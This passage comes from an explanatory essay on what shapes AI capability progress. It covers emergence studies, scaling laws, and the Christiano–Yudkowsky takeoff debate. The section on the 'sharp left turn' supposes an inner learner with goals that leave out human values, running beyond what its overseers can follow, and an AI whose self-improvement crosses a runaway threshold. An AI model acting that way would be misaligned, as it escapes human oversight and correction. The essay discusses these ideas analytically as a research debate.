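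Some of the jumps that Wei's team found came from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. But Barez and colleagues cite several studies that also found sharp transitions with continuous measures.

### One recipe, many seeds

To find out how much chance determines when a skill appears, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used far more random seeds than developers normally do.

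The researchers first trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. With a single seed at each size, the researchers would have seen a smooth curve or a sudden jump depending on which seeds they picked. Over all the seeds, the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size.

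No model with one or two layers learned the skill, and the proportion of successful runs jumped at three layers. The researchers interpret three layers as the minimum size needed to learn it, though many runs did so only at much larger sizes.

Training large language models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they used a substitute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture. The smaller model gave these results:

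| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost all runs near 0%, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% (the score from guessing) or higher |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |

At a 10% share, every run of the larger model scored around 25% or higher. The split in the smaller model persisted when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous loss on the MMLU questions, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. The ordinary pretraining loss formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have told which runs had the skill.

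This experiment has a weakness as evidence about pretraining because the original models could already answer multiple-choice questions, so the models in these runs were relearning a skill after partial damage. The skill was mostly giving answers in the right format.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler but wrong rule based on word order. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule, but some trained with the same data and hyperparameters learned the wrong one, so chance affected which ability a model acquired, not only when it acquired it.

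### What happens inside the model when a skill appears

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied timing in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, had ten seeds each. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for most of it.

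The researchers gave every model four small tasks: finish copying a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out from a sentence about John and Mary which of them was receiving something. They counted a skill as acquired once the correct next token became the model's most likely prediction.

Models trained with different seeds learned to copy the string at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models learned it at 160 million weights and at 410 million, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In a typical run, the probability of the correct token stayed close to zero for thousands of steps and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

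To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same text, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with the pattern from the later checkpoint, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. When they replaced the patterns of the top 16 heads together, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. The rest of the network was already nearly able to do the task, but these heads were not yet attending to the right earlier tokens.

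Baherwani and colleagues then built artificial tasks in which they knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one, the network had to predict each of 16 output bits from three particular input bits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned another output bit. The order in which it learned the bits varied with the random seed. On a harder version with eight relevant bits, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but when the researchers biased its attention toward the correct pattern, it learned the task in under 1,000.

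These results support the idea that a model can learn a single skill suddenly, at a time that depends partly on luck. But they come from models with fewer than a billion weights and from simple tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more sophisticated skills. They also tested each skill mainly on one piece of text. When they tried several texts for the copying task, the same model learned to complete them at different training steps, so it did not learn to copy strings all at once.

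Other research found less variation between seeds. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially.

### Can developers bring a skill forward?

The argument is weakest on timing. Patching attention heads can't be used to schedule when a skill appears, because the researchers had to copy the patterns from a later checkpoint that already had the skill. Patching brought the skill forward by at most about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. But the same body of work includes several ways to change the timing that don't need a finished model.

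- **Data:** In the MMLU experiment, raising the share of relevant text from 5% to over 20% took the smaller model from almost universal failure to consistent success at the format.
- **Architecture:** Olsson's team built part of the induction mechanism into the attention computation. Models with a single layer then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned it sooner. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, networks with more attention heads learned faster.
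- **Earlier training:** Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on synthetic patterns before starting on ordinary text. The skill of completing a repeated word tended to appear earlier, but the skill of continuing a list did not consistently do so. They used only four seeds, which is few for something that varies so much.

Developers can also predict some skills. Barez and colleagues describe a method from 2024 in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, measured how much sooner the skill appeared as they added examples, and extended the trend. The method predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the skill.

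There may also be warning signs inside the network. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), models built up internal features gradually while their scores stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. But Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism, then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints, which is much easier than recognising a mechanism nobody has seen.

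Developers therefore have some control over how likely a model is to learn a skill and when it learns it on average, but not over what happens in a particular run. This matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn. With a single full-size run, a frontier developer has only one chance for the model to learn those skills.

### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how total progress could be smooth even if every skill arrived suddenly. It assumes that a network learns separate pieces, called quanta, such as a fact or a procedure, and that it has either learned a piece or not. Some quanta are useful on many tokens and others on very few, and the network learns the most useful first.

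Suppose the kth most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive number. A network that has learned the first n skills still does badly on the tokens that need the others. Adding up the shares of all the skills after the nth gives a total proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to the number of weights N, so

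reducible loss ∝ N^(−α)

This is a power law like the one developers fit to real models, although each skill in it arrives abruptly.

The formula also gives the size of each jump. Learning one more skill after the first n lowers the reducible loss by a fraction of about α/n. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia models. With that value, the skill after the tenth would cut the reducible loss by about 0.8%, and the skill after the ten-thousandth by about 0.0008%, which is too little to notice on a loss chart.

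They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to say whether the sum of three particular bits, out of a hundred, was odd or even. As they increased the size of the network or the amount of training, the network learned the subtasks one by one, each fairly suddenly, and the average loss fell smoothly along a power law.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights. On a few tokens the loss fell sharply at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions depend on many skills at once, but acknowledge a simpler possibility, that much of what models learn isn't divided into discrete pieces. Because they had only one run at each size, some of the sharp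 drops could have been noise.

If the theory is right, it weakens the argument from jumps in two ways. First, overall progress need not be abrupt even if individual skills appear abruptly. Second, when a skill appears is partly predictable, because the number of training steps needed to learn it is inversely proportional to how often it is useful. Doubling a skill's share of the training text would halve the steps needed to learn it.

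That second prediction depends on the model. In the "domino" model from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, so adding text for a skill would mainly make the network learn it earlier in the sequence. The two models predict different exponents for how loss falls with training steps, but for α = 0.083 the exponents are 0.077 in Michaud and colleagues' model and 0.083 in the domino model, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

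### When the sum would stop being smooth

The jumps average out in the quantization model because there are many of them, they are small, and they arrive at different times. A jump is visible only if one of those conditions fails.

A score can jump when a test depends on only a few skills. Michaud and colleagues expect a score to rise sharply if the task needs a single skill or several learned close together, and gradually if the skills are learned far apart. A score can also jump while each skill improves smoothly, because success rates multiply when a task combines several skills, according to work cited in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). An index that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, will hide most jumps of both kinds.

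Skills could also arrive together because they depend on the same earlier skill. Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent, but they say a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. Induction heads are the best-known candidate for a shared prerequisite, and their formation left a visible bump in the loss.

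If a shared prerequisite let a network double its number of skills at once, the formula above implies that its reducible loss would fall by 1 − 2^(−0.083), or only about 5.6%. Doubling the network's size would produce the same drop. The change would look modest on a chart of loss, although it could greatly raise scores on tests that use the new skills.

A skill can also be useful to people while barely affecting the loss. If that skill were finding flaws in software or designing experiments, people would notice its arrival immediately. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that valuable abilities will arrive smoothly.

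The argument from jumps succeeds in part. It applies to smoothness, mainly for single skills and for clusters of skills that share a prerequisite. It also applies to the profile at the margin, since whether a model acquires a skill it is barely able to learn can depend on chance. It doesn't apply to the slope, because the average over many skills can rise at the same rate whichever random seed a developer uses.

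### The argument from regularity

Another argument is that the shape of the scaling law seems to depend little on developers' ingenuity. Loss falls along a power law for teams with different models, data and engineers. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured at OpenAI three years earlier on other models. If design choices mattered much, the argument goes, the curves should differ more. The pace of progress would then depend on how much compute developers use for gradient descent.

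Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" provides the historical part of the argument. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, building in human knowledge of the problem helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better.

Sutton's lesson weakens the case that the development process shapes progress, but less than it seems to. Byrnes points out that people designed the winning methods. Sutton was also writing about decades, whereas the capability trajectory concerns the next model and the one after it. A change that helps for two years and then becomes useless can still determine how fast capabilities improve over those two years.

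The exponent may not be as fixed as the argument requires. If Gundlach and colleagues' results from very small models hold at scale, most engineering shifts the curve without changing its exponent, but an occasional invention, such as the Transformer, does change it.

In the quantization model, the exponent α comes from the training text, because it describes how quickly skills become rarer. Changing the data mixture might therefore change α, but changing the architecture wouldn't. If a developer raised α from 0.083 to 0.1 by changing the mixture, making the model ten times larger would cut the reducible loss by about 21% instead of 17%. Nobody has shown that developers can do this for a frontier model, but the possibility means that a stable exponent could reflect developers' similar choices of text as well as something inherent in gradient descent.

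Scaling curves also stay straight partly because engineers find out what breaks at each new model size and fix it. They normally fit scaling laws to runs in which they have already adjusted the learning rate and the split of compute between model size and data for each scale. Without those adjustments the curve can bend badly, as it does when a wider network keeps a narrow one's learning rate or when a developer follows the Kaplan rule to large scale. Published fits can also leave out a model that misses the trend, as Michaud and colleagues did with the largest Pythia model when they measured the scaling exponent.

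One can accept all of this and still think that gradient descent mostly determines the trajectory of AI progress. The repairs keep a large run close to the scaling curve, but they don't explain why the curve exists. Michaud and colleagues' theory is one explanation, based on the structure of text and on what gradient descent learns first.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that gradient descent governs the slope, but only jointly with growth in compute, which neither gradient descent nor the development process fully controls. It also gives some support to smoothness, at least in loss. It has no bearing on the profile, since two models with nearly the same loss can have very different skills.

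### The argument from takeover

The remaining argument, the "sharp left turn", concerns a possible future break in the trajectory. It relies on a comparison with human history:

1. Evolution built the human brain slowly, through small changes in genes.
2. People then began to gain abilities through learning and culture, far faster than genes could change.
3. Gradient descent might likewise build a model that gains abilities by some process of its own.
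4. If that process became faster than gradient descent, capability would stop following the curve that gradient descent had set and would rise at the new process's pace.

Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human jump had a cause that AI development doesn't share. In most animal species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Humans overcame this by passing knowledge on through culture.

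His estimate of the effect uses deliberately cautious numbers. If a brain makes two learning updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in culture, culture would still accumulate about 100,000 updates for every step of evolution. On this account, culture began to preserve what brains learned, without any sudden improvement in the brain's ability to learn.

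Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They tune on small models and then put a very large amount of compute into one run, rather than training millions of tiny models and deleting each one to keep only a slight change to the recipe. They usually start each new model from random weights, but each run is so much larger than the last that reusing the old compute would add little. If every run used ten times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier runs together would equal only about 11% of the newest run's compute.

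He says that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to create an obvious inner learner whose goals did not mention human values, give it around a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this a bad way to build capable AI, even apart from the danger.

One of Pope's supporting guesses now looks doubtful. He thought OpenAI probably used less compute in total to tune GPT-4's architecture and training process than it used in the final run. Denain and Wu's estimate for 2024 implies that OpenAI spent more than nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, though the other compute includes basic research and unreleased models. Even so, a ninefold difference is tiny beside the billionfold one in his explanation of human history.

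### Replies to Pope

Critics of the essay object first to the word "no" in its title. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, people would reasonably have become more confident that AI would improve gradually, so the sudden growth that happened instead must count at least a little in the other direction. Pope would answer that once the cause of that growth is known, and known to be absent in AI, the comparison provides no further evidence. His case therefore depends on how well anyone understands the cause.

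Cultural transmission seems to need something else before it produces rapid growth. Chimpanzees pass some tool use from one generation to the next without having built anything like a civilization, and human ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before they farmed. Other factors, such as language, larger populations or more reliable copying, may have been necessary, and it is unclear which of these mattered most. If the main factor was a modest improvement in the brain, the human case would look more like a warning about AI than Pope allows.

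The critics also think his conditions are too strict. A developer could create an inner learner by accident. It would need only enough optimization to improve faster at the abilities that matter, not a billion times more than gradient descent. And its overseers might supervise it in name without being able to follow what it was doing.

Deployed language models also have a mild version of the limitation Pope describes in animals. A model with fixed weights can learn from the text in its context, but whatever it works out is lost when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. Systems that keep useful notes, or successors that train on the best of their predecessors' work, would preserve some of that learning. We don't know how much capability this would add. The gain could be large if models already learn a great deal in use that nobody keeps, or small if developers' training data already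 contain most of it.

Pope accepts that AI progress could become rapid in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. They could also seek out new data, for example by running a fast cycle of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than what came before. He also expects narrower gains, since a model would need new training data for each new area. Critics reply that both routes closely resemble culture, in which each generation improves what the next learns from, and that a research workforce running at computer speed could still speed up progress enormously.

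If the takeover argument succeeds, it applies to both slope and smoothness, because progress would speed up at a point that we would have no reason to expect from earlier models. It applies to the profile only if the new learning process is general. On Pope's account, the gains would follow the data, whereas the comparison with human history suggests gains in many areas at once.

However, a takeover would not necessarily mean that gradient descent governs progress. An AI that does AI research works in the outer loop, as OpenAI's coding agents already do in part. Gradient descent would have produced the researcher, but the faster progress would come from better recipes. The case for gradient descent is more direct if a model keeps learning after its training run, without anyone having to design a successor.

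## The case that the development process governs the trajectory

Labs choose what to improve, measure how useful their models are, keep the changes that help and spend billions of dollars looking for more. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks this makes usefulness rise gradually. Progress may also be gradual because each generation combines so many small improvements that no single one matters much. Anyone making either argument has to account for the few big changes labs have made to their recipes since 2020.

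### Selecting for usefulness

Christiano set out his argument in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Some people expect it to be sudden because humans pulled far ahead of other apes within a few million years, a short time for evolution. Christiano disagrees for these reasons:

1. Natural selection favoured chimpanzees that left more offspring. Making technology, doing science and building up culture had little to do with that.
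2. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at those things without spreading through the population.
3. Once such abilities began to affect how many offspring our ancestors left, selection began to act on them, and they improved quickly.
4. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step.
5. When people are already working hard to improve something, they have usually found the cheap improvements, so it gets better in small steps.
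6. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise gradually.

Christiano gives two reasons why selection was slow to favour culture. Selection can't favour a trait for its benefits to descendants many generations later. And culture mostly benefits the group, while the individual who passes on knowledge gains very little.

The argument allows for jumps in abilities that nobody is selecting for. Christiano accepts that something like the human jump often happens inside a training run, where gradient descent can suddenly begin to improve a skill it had neglected. But he says this doesn't happen to AI researchers as a group. On this view, the development process keeps overall usefulness growing smoothly even when single skills jump during training.

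Even a gradual takeoff would bring rapid economic growth. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, far above anything in the modern record. He gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance.

### Why chimpanzees lack culture

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines the comparison with chimpanzees and suggests three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, with rough odds on which matters most. Selection may not have acted directly on cultural skills, which is Christiano's explanation (45%). Culture may not be much use to an animal until its other abilities are close to human (40%). Or cultural skills may be too complex for an animal to acquire before then (15%).

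If culture only pays off late, the jump came from the nature of intelligence, and selecting for culture from the start would not have removed it. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland, backed by simulations, which suggests that culture becomes rapidly more useful as copying becomes more accurate. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and the skill dies out at the first failure. On average, the first failure comes at copy number

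1/(1 − p)

At p = 0.90, that is the tenth copy, at 0.95 the twentieth, and at 0.99 the hundredth. A small, steady improvement in copying therefore makes skills last much longer, and a species could go quite quickly from losing its inventions to accumulating them. One commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others. A species might learn to pass on fishing long before house-building, so the number of skills it kept could still grow smoothly.

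Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Ngo was asking how good evolution is at finding improvements, but Christiano's argument depends on what it selects for. A monkey with a little more culture than its neighbours doesn't obviously have more children, so selection had nothing to act on. Even if people were no better than evolution at finding improvements, Shah would expect gradual progress as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

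He gave the hypothetical example of a student who works on physics for years, then needs abstract algebra for a research problem and learns it far faster than a beginner would. A graph of her algebra skill would show a jump that a graph of her physics skill would not, because she had been working on physics all along.

Ngo answered that culture eventually helps fitness enormously, so one can equally well describe evolution as selecting for fitness but doing it badly. He proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. Shah thought the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than human history was, at least if the breeders could reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would look about the same. Nobody can run that experiment, so this part of the debate rests on guesses.

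### Looking in the wrong place

Ngo's other objection is that even if AI developers select for usefulness, they may overlook a simple, powerful idea for years, as most AI researchers did with neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. He gave only a 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple change that would make AI much better.

He thinks such oversights could matter more in AI than in other technologies because compute keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea. If ideas and compute are substitutes, a lab can make up for a missing idea by buying more chips, and the growth in compute smooths progress. If they are complements, the idea becomes more valuable as compute grows, and the unused gain builds up as an overhang. Suppose an idea is worth a factor of 2 today, and that factor grows by half with each tenfold increase in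 compute. A lab that adopts it now gains 2× immediately and the rest gradually as compute grows. A lab that finds it after compute has grown a thousandfold gains 2 × 1.5³, or 6.75×, all at once.

The Kaplan rule, the standard advice from 2020 to 2022 on dividing compute between model size and data, provides a test. The rule was wrong, although capable researchers at several companies were trying hard to lower the loss. The waste of compute grew with scale, to about sevenfold at 10^23 operations, as Ngo would expect if ideas and compute are complements.

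Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a factor of 7 is worth only about 15 months of growth. If reducible loss falls with compute to the power −0.1, correcting the error would lower it by about 18%. DeepMind's Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher for the same compute, but its lead was far smaller than that of humans over chimpanzees.

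Ngo was therefore right that a whole field can look in the wrong direction for two years. Christiano can reply that the loss was modest and that competition gave developers a strong reason to find the mistake. But the example is biased, because people found this error and no one can list the oversights that remain undiscovered.

The Transformer may be a larger example. In a 2021 discussion of Christiano's views, one commenter argued that recurrent networks such as LSTMs stopped improving at around 100 million weights. They said that without Transformers, labs would have tried a huge recurrent network, seen disappointing results and stopped scaling. Christiano replied that nobody can observe what other researchers would have invented instead, and that attention was already popular in combination with LSTMs.

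He also agreed that an overhang would produce an abrupt takeoff if the methods in use stopped improving at 10^25 operations, researchers were working with budgets of 10^30, and a new method were more than ten times as efficient. He doubted that this would happen, because he expects fields to progress more smoothly as they grow.

### Cliffs and proxies

Christiano's conclusion also depends on direct selection producing gradual change. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, an early reply, questions this. Evolution and gradient descent both take small steps from where they are. If small steps took apes to human intelligence in a short time, the landscape must contain steep slopes or cliffs. A search for the steepest improvement in intelligence would be more likely to find one than a search aimed at something else.

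Experiments on small networks support part of this reply. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, gradient descent optimized the loss directly, yet the loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Selecting directly for a quantity therefore doesn't guarantee that it improves smoothly. Developers also need many routes to improvement, so that some advance while others plateau.

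The same reply points out that developers select for narrow measures that stand in for intelligence, not for intelligence itself. Ngo makes a similar point, which he calls capabilities misspecification. Developers may train on the tasks easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills carry over to others. An important ability that nobody measures would then be in the same position as culture in chimpanzees, and could improve abruptly.

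### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's essay in September 2021 and then debated him over several days. He argued that what evolution selected for matters less than Christiano thinks. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could eventually build nuclear reactors, so designs exist in which a small change brings a huge range of new abilities. AI developers might reach such a design too, whatever they are selecting for.

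Christiano's argument is compatible with such designs being possible, but it depends on developers building weaker, useful versions first. If some system could improve itself explosively in a day, he expects that a system built years earlier could have done so in a month and would therefore have started the process.

Yudkowsky argued that nearly the same technology can give very different results. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads to an average of k neutrons in the next round. At k = 0.999, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 neutrons in total before the reaction dies out. At k = 1.001, which is 0.2% higher, the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000-fold after 10,000. An AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold.

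Christiano answered that AI overtakes human researchers when the two are equally fast, so he saw no reason for it to be thousands of times faster at that point. If human researchers improve AI at a rate of 1 a year and AI systems contribute 0.1, doubling annually, the total rises from 1.1 to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.2 over five years. Progress speeds up a great deal, but no single year brings a jump. If the AI contribution doubled every week instead, the same increase would take five weeks. Christiano expected the doubling to take something like a year at the crossover, while Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to make the comparison.

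The one concrete case Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Go programs had improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year since 1980, and Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a break in that trend. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's strongest later system was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised his estimate to about ten.

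His explanation was that earlier Go programs were mostly the work of individuals, while DeepMind brought a large team and far more compute. He thinks such big jumps become rare once an industry is spending billions. Yudkowsky replied that the decisive system might come from a part of a well-funded field where nobody has spent much yet. This is close to Ngo's worry about overhang, and the Kaplan rule makes it harder to dismiss because that rule concerned a basic design choice at well-funded labs.

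Yudkowsky also complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then explained away every exception. Christiano supported the default with research by the group AI Impacts, which found that sharp breaks were rare in the history of technology. He also pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that could come true before a takeoff, but Yudkowsky offered few.

Progress since then fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's on one point. Christiano expected large jumps for individual projects but not for the best available systems. Since the end of 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen only in small steps, even though Meta's best score made a large jump. This is little evidence for or against Yudkowsky's main claim, which concerns systems more capable than any so far.

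### Adding up many small changes

Suppose a new generation of models combines twenty changes, each worth a factor of 1.1 in compute. Together they give 1.1^20, or 6.7×, and if one fails, the lab still gets 6.1×. If the generation instead depends on a single change worth 6.7×, the lab gets nothing when that change fails.

Chance also matters less when a lab makes many small changes. Say a lab tries forty changes, and each has an even chance of producing a 1.1× gain. About 73% of the time, between 17 and 23 will work, giving a total gain of 5.1× to 9.0×. A lab that bets on one large change with even odds gets nothing half the time.

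Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, applied this reasoning to technology in general. He said that with thousands or millions of people contributing, past inventions have been small and numerous enough for the law of large numbers to work fairly well. He expected AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems contribute to research, but he thought a huge algorithmic breakthrough at the same moment would be a separate, unlikely coincidence.

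Small changes can add up to a large improvement. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants cut the training time 15-fold through 21 changes to almost every part of the recipe, an average speedup of about 14% per change.

The averaging argument requires the changes to succeed or fail independently, and they often don't. Gains overlap when two changes fix the same problem. A lab can also make a mistake that affects every test, such as using too few tokens per weight, and then adopt twenty changes that all help less than expected at full size.

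A more serious problem is that small changes account for only a minority of the measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their total, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and the corrected split of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives rough estimates for other improvements. Mixture-of-experts designs gave perhaps 2×, or 3× with the refinements in DeepSeek-V3. Five other changes, including the activation function and the tokenizer, together gave less than 1.5×, and the paper's guess for the tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out is another 2×. Even the higher figures multiply to only 9×, compared with the 352× that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the Transformer.

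Epoch AI raises the possibility that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress is improvement in data quality. A data mixture usually improves through many separate additions and filters, so the effects of individual changes would average out more than they do for architecture.

A single large invention can still produce smooth progress if its advantage grows with scale. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. A lab that switched when the two designs were equally good, and then increased its compute tenfold in each generation, would gain an extra 2.4× each time. A lab that switched three generations later would gain about 14× in one step. The exponents come from very small models, so these figures are uncertain, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact values.

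Averaging explains why progress is smooth between large inventions, and growing compute can spread out the benefit of a large invention that labs adopt early. Neither prevents a jump when labs are late to find an invention whose benefit depends on scale.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was an attempt to improve mainly through a larger pretraining run. In a recorded conversation that April, members of the team said they had begun work about two years earlier and had done large test runs before the main one. They still started the main run with unsolved problems.

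GPT-4.5 got a lukewarm reception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned at the release that it wasn't a reasoning model and wouldn't top the benchmarks. In July 2025 OpenAI withdrew it from its API for outside developers, saying that the newer GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5 did. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and the exact figures are uncertain.

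According to Epoch AI, until recently developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more post-training compute productively, by training models to reason at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and still reach the same performance.

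| | GPT-4.5 | Smaller model with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | $200 million | $20 million |
| Post-training | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $202 million | $22 million |

These figures show the size of the saving, not what OpenAI paid.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes longer and needs more compute for experiments, and good post-training data takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

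GPT-5 came from a larger search for training recipes and a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, and it beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 is the best example at the frontier of the development process raising capability without more compute for gradient descent.

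GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, or roughly 56-fold in total. Some developers trained far larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat the best competing models, so the size of the final training run was a poor guide to which model was best.

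### The turn to reasoning models

The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and capability on Epoch AI's index has risen almost twice as fast since that year as it did before. This acceleration looks like strong support for the view that recipes determine the pace of progress, since people chose to change the recipe.

The causal claim is plausible but not firmly established. Epoch AI split its series at April 2024, about five months before the new methods appeared, so either the date is imprecise or something else also helped. Record-setting reasoning models have improved faster than other models, but developers put their best data and most of their effort into reasoning models. Spending on research compute was also growing quickly. Nobody has published a frontier-scale comparison in which one lab kept the old recipe and the same budget.

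Epoch AI's account of post-training does suggest how the change could have steepened the slope. By one estimate, developers increased post-training compute tenfold every four months, or tripled it about every two months. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs take about eight months to triple. If tripling either yields about the same progress, progress from post-training would have been roughly four times as fast while that growth lasted.

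Growth that fast can't last, because post-training that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining after eight months, and each tripling after that would take a large share of the whole budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected the rapid growth to last at most a little over a year. The index was still on its trend line in September 2026, but it is too soon to tell whether the slope will fall. If it does, the turn to reasoning will look more like a large one-off gain, spread over two years, than a permanent speedup.

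The change may also have been a one-off jump. Epoch AI's curve fits mostly supported that, but didn't rule out a gradual acceleration. A tenfold saving in pretraining equals about 17 months of growth at fivefold a year. That is larger than one would expect from a single invention under the twenty-change argument, and it came from the development process that is supposed to keep progress smooth.

Christiano could accept a step of that size. In 2021 he said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than it cost, but that a tenfold return in a case picked for its success would not surprise him. In Epoch AI's example, the saving is $180 million on one run, against billions spent on research compute that year. He could add that reasoning models used little post-training compute at first and improved steadily as developers added more, as he would expect of a new technology.

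Gradient descent also played a larger role in the change than the phrase "people chose it" suggests. Developers decided to reward correct answers and built the tasks, but gradient descent found the reasoning strategies, just as it finds skills in pretraining. Developers' choices explain the timing of the change and where the gains were largest, mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer.

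That emphasis supports Ngo's point about measurement. Developers improved what they could score. In Hong's trials, even the models with the highest index scores fell short on Epoch AI's own work. Christiano's claim is about usefulness, so a smooth index supports it only to the extent that the index's tests measure useful work.
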